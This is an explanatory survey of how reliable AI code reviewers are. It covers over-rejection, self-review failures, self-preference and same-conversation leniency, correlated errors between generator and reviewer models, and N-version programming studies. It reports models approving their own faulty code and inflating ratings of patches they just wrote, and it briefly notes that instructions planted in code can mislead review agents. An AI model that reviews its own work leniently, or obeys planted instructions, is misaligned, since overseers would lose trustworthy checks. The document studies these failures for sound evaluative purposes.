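GPT-4.1 missed fewer faulty modules than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it rejected more than half of the correct ones. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will have high recall without understanding the code, so Mahmud also checked the explanations. Across all the models, 94% of correct rejections named the real defect. Llama, however, named it in only 41% of the faulty modules, although it rejected 74% of them.

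Some of the over-rejection came from the answer format. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason, and in 15 answers the model's reasoning contradicted the verdict it had given. Asking GPT-4.1 to trace the logic before giving a verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%. Taking the majority verdict from five answers by the same model didn't help, because the five were nearly always identical.

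Most of the faulty modules contained real mistakes by code-writing models. On 42 designs, Mahmud compared these real faults with planted ones, made by changing a single operation in the correct module. Reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 planted ones. Recall measured on simple planted faults may therefore be too high.

Even the real faults were an easy case. The model can read the whole module at once, so no harness has to select code for it. The specification defines correct behavior, so the reviewer only has to decide whether one small piece of code matches it. But nobody has told the shop's reviewer that customers may see only their own orders, and the code that should enforce this rule may be in another file.

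### When the fault isn't in one place

AI reviewers did less well in a study of COBOL, an old language still used in business systems. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026) tested four AI judges that IBM used to assess generated programs. On 100 programs with several planted faults each, the judges found about 45% to 63% of the faults.

Experts had earlier examined the faults that similar AI reviewers missed. Many depended on how distant lines worked together or on the order in which the program ran them, such as when one line used a file before another opened it. Others were omissions, such as a call with no check on whether it had succeeded. Each line can look fine by itself, as in the shop's order page.

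The 45% to 63% figure is an imprecise measure of recall. Fandina and colleagues counted only the faults that the judge or a rule-based checker found, which inflates recall by leaving out faults that both missed. But they had built the checker from earlier judges' misses, so the total also contains an unusual number of faults that judges find hard, which lowers recall. COBOL is rare in training data too, so distance between lines can't explain the whole gap with the Verilog results.

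Giving the judges the checker's findings as hints raised the best judge to 74%. But with hints, the judges repeated only about 45% to 70% of the issues they had found unaided. An auditor should therefore run the judge both with and without hints and combine the results.

### Small programs with an unstated requirement

Short programs are also hard to review if the requirement leaves out security. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) generated 63,684 programs for 899 tasks with hidden security tests and descriptions that never mentioned security.

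Their method, SPLASH, asks a model to review a program in two ways, once for security and once for style, and to copy out any code that needs no change. The software doesn't let the model write an answer. It feeds in the original program and records the probability that the model would have copied each token. The score of a token is

audit pressure = log(probability in the style review) − log(probability in the security review)

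One program passed a customer's formula to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. At the token after `eval`, the style reviewer assigned the original code a probability of 51% and the security reviewer assigned it less than 1%, so the pressure, which is the log of the ratio, was at least log(51), or 3.9. SPLASH adds up the positive scores in each statement and takes the highest total as the program's score. A missing check can also raise the score, because the security reviewer assigns a high probability to the check at the point where the program continues without it.

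SPLASH chooses among several programs that a model has written for the same task. When a set contained both secure and insecure working programs, it picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. Asking the same reviewing model whether each program was vulnerable did equally well, but that doesn't locate the vulnerability, whereas SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs.

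Choosing among a model's programs for a task helps only if at least one working program is secure. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other working program the model wrote for the task was also insecure, so an auditor who keeps the best of six can still end up with a vulnerable one.

SPLASH misses most flaws when used as a detector. When Rahman and colleagues allowed false alarms on 12% of secure programs, it flagged 32% of the insecure ones. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 21%, static analysers 18%, and SPLASH and the analysers together 37%. These programs are about as short as those in Farrag's study, where models caught 99%. The two studies differ in languages, models and faults, but unstated requirements probably explain much of the gap. Every judge did poorly on tasks where the security tests enforced a limit that the description never gave.

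### Filtering a scanner's alarms

Many teams use AI reviewers to sort alarms from static analysers. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, ran four scanners on a benchmark of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. At least one scanner flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best AI agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%.

The same agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22%). If the scanners had flagged all the real ones, filtering would have raised precision from 52% to about 93% and lowered recall from 100% to 78%. When a weaker scanner has already missed some vulnerabilities, filtering lowers recall further. On Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, CodeQL's recall would fall from 34% to about 26% if the filter dismissed the same share of the real vulnerabilities it flagged.

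The losses varied widely by type of flaw. The agent dismissed about 1% of SQL injections but 84.5% of weak hashing cases, where a program scrambles data such as passwords with a method that attackers can defeat. Xiong and Zhang suggest the agent treats alarms about weak hashing as advice about good practice. This would be a bad mistake for a shop, because weakly hashed passwords do no harm until someone steals the database.

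Results on real projects depended heavily on the agent. In one sample of 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, the Claude agent recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real flaws. In a Java sample, an agent running GPT-5 recognised 93% of the false alarms but dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws, while the same software running DeepSeek dismissed no real flaws but left most of the false alarms in place. A team should measure both rates on its own code before it lets an agent close alarms. Until then, it can use the agent's verdicts to decide which alarms people read first, without removing any from the list.

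### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Traditionally, a colleague reads each change before it goes into a product. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that this should stop for routine changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change can wait more than a day for comments. Agents can look for defects, enforce style and explain changes at any hour, for less money. The paper also argues that having people review AI-written code won't work, because code arrives faster than they can read it and they end up approving whatever looks right and passes its tests.

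Monperrus's criticism of human review is persuasive. He cites research at Microsoft which found that reviewers rarely catch deep faults, and the merged pull requests that Semgrep flagged support this. His case for agents as reviewers is weaker. He presents no new data and relies partly on agents' scores on SWE-bench, which tests writing patches, not reviewing them. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but in Farrag's study the model reversed 28 of its 167 rejections of supposedly correct programs when it reviewed them again.

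Monperrus answers five objections:

- **Agents miss defects, and may approve code without expressing doubt.** He proposes that several independent agents must agree before a change goes in, and that developers train agents to admit uncertainty. Requiring agreement reduces misses only if the agents miss different faults, and every added reviewer can also reject correct code.
- **A model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write.** His answer is to use specialised security models for the final check. Mythos's results make this more plausible, though they don't show what it misses.
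- **An attacker can plant instructions in code to mislead the agent.** Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defence.
- **Agents may not understand a system's long-term design.** He replies that people should settle this in design documents and separate architecture reviews, since reviewers of individual changes rarely do so anyway.
- **Someone has to answer for ethical and legal consequences.** He would deal with these when setting requirements and by monitoring the product after release, and keep human approval for high-risk or regulated code.

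His proposal is most convincing for small changes with a clear requirement, where the best models now catch nearly every fault. It is less convincing for the shop's newsletter box, because a person has to decide whose interests the design should serve before an agent can check it.

The plan also depends on agents calling in a person when they are unsure. If the harness left the nightly renewal task out of the model's context, the model has no reason to be unsure, and the change passes review with no issues flagged.

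## When a model reviews its own work

The cheapest way for the retailer to have her shop's code reviewed is to use the assistant that wrote it. She can ask it to check the code in the same chat, or paste the code into a new one. This self-review can fail for three reasons, which people often confuse but which need different remedies. First, the model may lack the knowledge to recognize the error, or may fail to apply a rule it has learned. Second, it may rate a certain style of code more highly, and its own code happens to be in that style. Third, it may judge the code more leniently because it has just written it in the same conversation.

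### A division that changes its answer

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, tested self-review on a common job, converting old programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Suppose the retailer has an old script that works out how many boxes a batch of mugs will fill:

```
def full_boxes(mugs, per_box):
    return mugs / per_box
```

When Python 2 divides one whole number by another, it rounds down, so 5/2 gives 2. In Python 3, 5/2 gives 2.5. If a model converts a script that counts full boxes and leaves the division unchanged, the script still runs without a warning but reports 2.5 full boxes. The correct conversion replaces `/` with `//`, which rounds down in both versions.

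Reddy and colleagues collected 60 short snippets. Twenty had a trap of this kind, 20 used outdated syntax or functions with an obvious replacement, and 20 were controls, such as `a + b`, that needed no real conversion. Eleven models converted every snippet under three differently worded prompts, producing 1,980 conversions. The researchers compared the results with what the original code returns in Python 2.

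The models changed the behaviour in 39.7% of the conversions with traps (262 of 660), compared with 12.7% of those with outdated syntax and 7.0% of the controls. The rate was 57% for traps involving numbers. Careful wording didn't reduce the changes. Across all the snippets, the models changed the behaviour in about 19% of conversions when given a plain instruction to preserve it, and in about 32% when the prompt mentioned other programs relying on the code.

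These rates depend on the test of equality. Reddy and colleagues counted a result as unchanged only if its value and its type both matched. For 4/2, Python 2 gives the whole number 2 and Python 3 gives the decimal 2.0. Python treats the two as equal, so a looser test would let this change through, but a program that uses the result to pick an item from a list will crash. With the looser test, the rate on the trap snippets fell from 39.7% to about 26.7%, so about 86 of the 262 changes affected only the type. (The paper uses 5/2 to illustrate these cases, but 2 and 2.5 are unequal under either test.)

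### Knowing the rule and not applying it

In a separate call, the researchers showed each model the old code and its own conversion, without saying who had written it, and asked whether the two behaved the same way. The models approved 83 of the 262 silent changes (31.7%).

Few models were close to that average. The table lists them by the paper's anonymous labels, with counts calculated from its percentages.

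| Model | Silent changes | Approved by the same model | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| M4 | 22 | 18 | 82 |
| M2 | 35 | 27 | 77 |
| M8 | 23 | 6 | 26 |
| M6 | 34 | 7 | 21 |
| Six others | 123 | 0 | 0 |

Three models account for 70 of the 83 approvals. An auditor relying on the average would expect self-review to catch about two thirds of these errors, but her own model might catch all or none of them.

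The perfect scores call for caution because the paper gives no false-alarm rate, and some of these models may simply have rejected most conversions. Two of the six models also changed 28% and 38% of the control snippets, which suggests that some of their failures were crude and therefore easy to reject, perhaps because the length limit cut their answers short. Those two models made 68 of the 123 changes in the last row.

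Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of M1's mistakes. In one review it correctly stated that `/` rounds down in Python 2 and doesn't in Python 3. It then noted that the new code used the same operator and concluded that "the behavior remains the same". In another review it asserted that the two versions divide in the same way. Some of the 83 approvals may be for changes only in type, which a reviewer could reasonably think harmless, but both explanations are still wrong.

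A model can also detect in review a flaw that it failed to avoid when writing. Blain and Noiseux gave five models 89 programs that the models themselves had written and in which the Z3 solver had confirmed a flaw. The models flagged 70 of them (79%), with miss rates from zero for Mistral Large to 33% for GPT-4o. Asking for a review is therefore worthwhile, because a model's first draft doesn't reflect everything it has learned.

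Researchers call revision without outside help intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often failed to improve their reasoning this way, and argues that the benefit depends on the task. The benefit also depends on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed and rewrote their own solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 solutions and broke six, which raised its pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired three and broke three, so its pass rate stayed at 91.4%.

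One possible explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are the ones it is least able to detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and the much more accurate DeepSeek only 16.7%. But the paper compares a few models and doesn't show that better models generally get worse at checking themselves.

### A taste for documented code

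Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output when it acts as a judge. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested for it by showing each model two solutions to the same small Python task, one of them its own, and asking which was better. They didn't tell the model who wrote either solution.

A model might choose its own code because that code is better, so a neutral model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the same pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini chose Claude's 63.4% of the time, a difference of 11.8 percentage points.

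The researchers then normalized the code with a program that removed comments, type hints and docstrings (the descriptions at the top of functions), renamed local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and gave all the code the same layout. The solutions passed as many tests as before. Claude now chose its own solution 47.8% of the time and Gemini chose Claude's 48.9% of the time, so the excess fell from +11.8 to −1.1 points.

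Claude apparently favoured documented code, and nearly all of its own solutions had some documentation. Even when it judged Gemini against DeepSeek, it picked the documented solution 76% of the time if only one had a docstring, although the prompt had told the judges to ignore comments and formatting unless they affected correctness. The models also didn't seem to recognise their own work. When they saw a single solution and had to say whether they had written it, their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

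This was the only clear case of self-preference among the four pairs of models that Barkhordar and Thapa tested. The programs were short and most of the models were small. Normalization also made 72 of the Claude and DeepSeek pairs of programs identical, which left 184 to judge, so the experiment could have missed a small remaining preference.

A model's preference for documented code is dangerous when the model chooses between two versions of a program. The model could pick a neatly commented order page without a permission check over an uncommented one that has the check. An auditor can strip the comments before the comparison. When she is looking for faults in a single program, however, comments may help the model work out what the code is meant to do, so it makes sense to have it review the commented version as well.

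Style can't explain every case of a model favoring its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned hidden tests into factual questions by asking judge models whether a program would pass each one. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it passed if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. For 10 of the 12 judges, this ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2.

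Missing knowledge would have much the same effect as a model's bias toward its own work. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when it writes the solution, it will probably misunderstand it again when it predicts the test result. Pombal and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by comparing programs of similar difficulty, and the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands. But they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all 12 judges, which doesn't capture what is hard for GPT-5 in particular.

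*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct control. It took questions that the judge had answered wrongly or less well than a rival, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a different model. If the judge favours that answer just as often, it is unsure of the question rather than favouring itself. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average of 39.1% of its vote, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. With this control, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance.

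Hiding the author's name may do little to stop a model from favouring its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, which removes style as a clue. Self-preference disappeared when the judging was blind, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it. An auditor should still leave such labels out, since doing so has no downside.

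### Judging in the same conversation

So far the reviewer has seen the code as something new. But in everyday use, people often ask the model "is that right?" right after it writes the code.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how this affects a model's judgement. GPT-5 wrote patches for real problems from SWE-bench and rated how likely they were to be correct. The benchmark's tests showed which patches passed. The researchers collected ratings in three ways. In the first, a user pasted the patch into a new conversation. In the second, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single answer.

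They scored the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two passing patches get 9 and 7, and two failing ones get 8 and 3. The passing patch has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and rating every passing patch above every failing one gives 1.

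When GPT-5 rated its code in a new conversation, it put the failing patch ahead of the passing one in about 1 in 100 pairs (AUROC 0.99). When it rated the code in the same turn it wrote it, that rose to about 11 in 100 (AUROC 0.89). Rating in a later turn gave an AUROC of 0.92. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, which is the worst pattern for an auditor because failing patches are the ones it needs to catch.

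Many developers would miss this problem because they test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples. They collect patches with known results, insert them into the conversation as if the model had written them, and check the ratings. But the model hasn't just produced those patches, so the leniency mostly doesn't appear. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in this way, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the later turn and the same turn. (Some of the difference could come from using another model as the rater, but across the models tested the inflation was also concentrated where a model rated its own patches.)

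The error carries over to any cut-off the developers choose. Suppose they decide to block patches rated below 6, because a typical failing patch in their test set gets a 4. In real use, the model has just written the failing patch and gives it a 7, so the patch goes through. To measure recall in real use, the developers have to let the model write new patches, have it rate them in the same format as in production, and run the tests.

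An earlier paper, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), found a similar effect on corrections. Models often left an error alone in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from a user. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts the average size of this blind spot at 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty output prompted many corrections, so the models were able to find errors they had left alone.

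### What a fresh session can cure

Reviewing code in a new chat is an easy way to remove the leniency that comes from having just written it, but the benefit won't always be large. In Song's experiment, a fresh session did only slightly better than a single review in the original session, and the difference could be due to chance.

A new chat can't supply knowledge the model lacks or make it apply a rule it ignores. Reddy and colleagues' reviews were already separate calls, and M1 still approved all 25 of its silent changes. The model's style preferences can also still affect the review, because the code keeps its comments and formatting. Normalizing the code removes those cues.

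Some current models are more likely to accept wrong code when it is their own, even if they start fresh and aren't told who wrote it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review finished changes to real projects. Half of the changes were wrong, and the reviewers could write and run tests. Three GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong changes but 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 showed smaller gaps, and the other four models showed no clear difference.

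These figures are far worse than GPT-5's 0.99, probably because the cases were harder. The wrong changes came from agents that could test their work and still submitted it as finished.

The GPT models also rejected fewer of their own correct changes (14% to 34%) than of other models' correct changes (45% to 61%). This is probably because a model interprets an ambiguous request the same way each time, so it judges code that follows that interpretation to be correct, whether or not the request meant that. If so, the problem is more that the model doesn't know what the request meant than that it favours its own code, and a new chat will produce the same interpretation.

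Information from outside the model helps more. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired between a third and a half of their mistakes in one attempt. The retailer can get that information about her packing script by running the old and new versions on the same input, five mugs packed two to a box, and comparing the outputs.

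## Whether generator and reviewer fail on the same cases

A fault in the shop's code reaches customers only if the coding assistant makes it and the reviewer misses it. Some tasks are hard for almost every model, and on those the assistant is more likely to make a mistake and the reviewer to miss it. An auditor who multiplies their average failure rates will therefore underestimate how many faults get through, because that calculation assumes the two failures are unrelated.

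Let g(x) be the chance that the generator makes an error on task x, and m(x) the chance that the reviewer misses that error. If E stands for the average over all tasks, then

share of real errors missed = E[g·m] ÷ E[g]

The fraction is the share of tasks on which an error gets through review, divided by the share on which the generator makes an error.

Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard. On an easy task, the generator has a 5% chance of an error and the reviewer a 10% chance of missing it. On a hard task, the chances are 60% and 70%. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 tasks.

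| Tasks | Number | Errors by the generator | Errors the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Hard | 100 | 60 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 105 | 46.5 |

The reviewer misses 44% of the generator's errors. Suppose the auditor tests the same reviewer by planting one fault in every task. The reviewer misses 90 of the 900 faults in easy tasks and 70 of the 100 in hard ones, or 16% overall. If she relies on that figure, she will expect the reviewer to miss about 17 of the generator's errors instead of 46 or 47.

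The formula can also be written as

share of real errors missed = E[m] + Cov(g, m) ÷ E[g]

Here E[m] is the 16%, and the second term adds the other 28 points. The covariance, Cov(g, m), is positive when the generator and the reviewer tend to do worse on the same tasks. A reviewer that misses 16% of errors on every task has zero covariance, so it would also miss 16% of the generator's errors. A reviewer that misses 17% on easy tasks and 7% on hard ones also averages 16%, but it would miss only 11% of the generator's errors. The test with evenly planted faults gives all three reviewers the same score.

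### Planted and natural faults

If the tasks fall into recognisable groups, the auditor can correct for this. She plants faults in each group, measures the miss rate, and weights it by the number of errors the generator itself makes in that group. In the example, the weights are 45 and 60, and the weighted average miss rate is 44%.

The weights have to come from something other than the reviewer, such as attacks or hidden tests. If she counted only the errors the reviewer reported, she would find 40.5 on easy tasks and 18 on hard ones, and her corrected miss rate would be 28%, still far too low.

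Weighting also doesn't help if planted faults are easier to see than natural ones in the same task. Mahmud's AI reviewers missed natural faults about three times as often as planted ones in the same circuit designs, possibly because a planted fault contradicts the code around it, whereas a model that misunderstands a requirement may write the rest of the code to match its misunderstanding.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

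Engineers faced the same question long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two programs fail together on one input in a million. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long.

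In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

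Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. Eight failed together on two of those tests.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by testing whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but at least two programmers handled only one of these values. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The same mistake can therefore look different in two programs' test results.

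Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They limited their conclusion to this one problem and to small programs, the longest of which had 1,004 lines. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

### Why independent work isn't enough

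Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. They give each input a number θ(x), the share of all programmers whose program would get it wrong. For two programs picked at random,

chance that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just the first term, E[θ]². The second term is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so independently written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

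If θ takes the values of g in the earlier example, two programs fail together on 3.8% of tasks, compared with 1.1% if their failures were independent. Majority voting only lowers the failure rate from 10.5% for one program to 7.1% for three and 6.9% for five. With more programs, the rate rises back towards 10%, because a very large vote is right on almost every easy task and wrong on almost every hard one.

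Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, teams in the original model choose how they work, while in the later model a higher authority makes them work differently from each other. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If one method does well where the other does badly, the programs can in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently.

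The formula for generator and reviewer has the same form, with g and m as the two patterns. Replacing the reviewer therefore helps most if the new one does better on the tasks where the generator often goes wrong. The gain in real systems is harder to estimate. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) found clear evidence that diverse programs are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more, because the dependence between them is hard to measure.

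### The experiment again, with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile specification to five coding agents. They tried 69 combinations, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently.

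Most of the faulty programs got two of the 15 launch conditions wrong, and a common cause was a mistake in geometry. Both conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in different languages. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

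The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program total. The other 47 averaged about 173, so discarding the worst program would have achieved most of the improvement without a vote.

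Ron and colleagues also report that 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. Most of these groups contained at least two flawless programs, which always win the vote. In the 7,000 groups with at most one flawless program, voting removed every failure in 1,548, or 22%.

Voting was therefore useful, mainly as protection against an unusually bad program. It couldn't correct the geometry mistake when two of the three programs shared it. Monperrus's separate proposal to have several AI agents approve each change has the same weakness.

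### Contest problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and the researchers kept those that passed three basic tests. They then compared each pair of programs with what chance would produce. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independence predicts

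expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ ÷ T

When two programs take the same ten tests and each fails four, they would share 1.6 failures on average if their failures were independent. If both fail the same four tests, they share 2.4 more than expected, which is three standard deviations.

On ordinary inputs, the pairs shared more failures than chance would produce, by an average of 2.04 standard deviations, and the excess was significant for 66% of them. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average excess was 3.39. Much of that rise could come from the larger number of tests, since edge cases had about twice as many and the same degree of overlap gives a higher score when there are more tests.

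Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The gain with five was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A team should therefore test its best model alone before paying to run several.

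The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, which was to work out how values on a grid connect, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored the layout. Different test results can come from the same misunderstanding, as they did with the three points in a line.

These studies measure whether two programs fail on the same cases, not whether a reviewer misses a fault in another's work. They most closely resemble a review in which the reviewer writes its own solution and compares the results, as in differential testing.

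### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one of them, Helm, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, which had up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

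Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Strong models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a more refined measure. The measure adjusts for accuracy, so two good models don't count as similar just because both are usually right, and it accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the paper also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues connect this with oversight because a model judging others' answers tends to favour those from models similar to itself.

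Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. A wrong answer therefore counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

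The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, so it is not a reviewer's miss rate. Suppose the reviewer is also wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If it approves only answers that match its own, it will approve 30% of the generator's errors (0.5 × 0.6). It will reject another 20% because they differ from its own wrong answers.

Several other differences make it risky to apply the figure to code. Exam writers often choose wrong options that look plausible, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than random guessers. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. A code reviewer can also run the program or trace what it does, and Farrag's models caught about 99% of faulty programs when the requirement was clear. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a reviewer would notice that something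 is absent, such as a permission check.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues also found the opposite for stronger models, whose failures were less like those of other models. The least correlated pair was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This may be because the weaker models shared simple faults, such as programs too slow for large inputs, that the stronger ones avoided. Most of the models they tested were small or mid-sized, and neither study tested the best current models, so it is not known whether those fail on the same programs.

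### Two reviews by one model, or one each by two

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function. The reviewers were Claude itself in a fresh session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Gemini models from Google.

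The table compares pairs of reviews. None of these reviewers saw the original request. The last two rows cover 29 artifacts, because one GPT-5.4 review failed.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 artifacts | 82 of 145 | 56.6 |

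The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Claude reviews, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). But its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only about four points, which could be due to chance. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. The mixed pair may have done better largely because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, and Song says the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reviewer ability from the effect of using different models.

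The overlap between reviews is some evidence that the models differ in which errors they find. Both reviews in the mixed pair found 41.2% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with an average of 52.2% for two Claude sessions. The 41.2% figure comes from a single pair of runs. Averages for Claude paired with other models ranged from 37% to 46%. Overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds, so it doesn't measure independence alone.

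The two models still tend to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the 94 errors that Claude missed (69%), but only 21 of the 56 that Claude found (38%). If their misses had been independent, the two reviews together would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, only raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The best reviewer may also depend on the type of artifact. Song scored reviewers by F1, which combines precision and recall. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7%, and GPT-5.4, given the original request, scored 37.2%. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. Each comparison rests on ten artifacts, and Song didn't test the differences for significance.

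The main comparison uses the first run, Claude's best, in which it found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30% to 43%, so the mixed pairs' advantage doesn't depend on the first run, though it may still reflect GPT-5.4's ability.

The software that matched reviews to planted errors could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without explaining the error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It also compared the reviews' wording with a Korean answer key, and may have given Claude too little credit because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Song repeated the comparison on an older public dataset and found no detectable advantage for a mixed pair.

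The experiment also measures whether two reviewers miss the same planted errors, but not whether a reviewer misses the errors Claude makes naturally. To find that out, researchers would have to collect natural errors from several generators and have every model review all of them. Cuadron and Gupta came closest to this with their finished code changes, where GPT models were more lenient towards their own errors but also accepted many errors made by other models.

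### Another developer or another kind of tool

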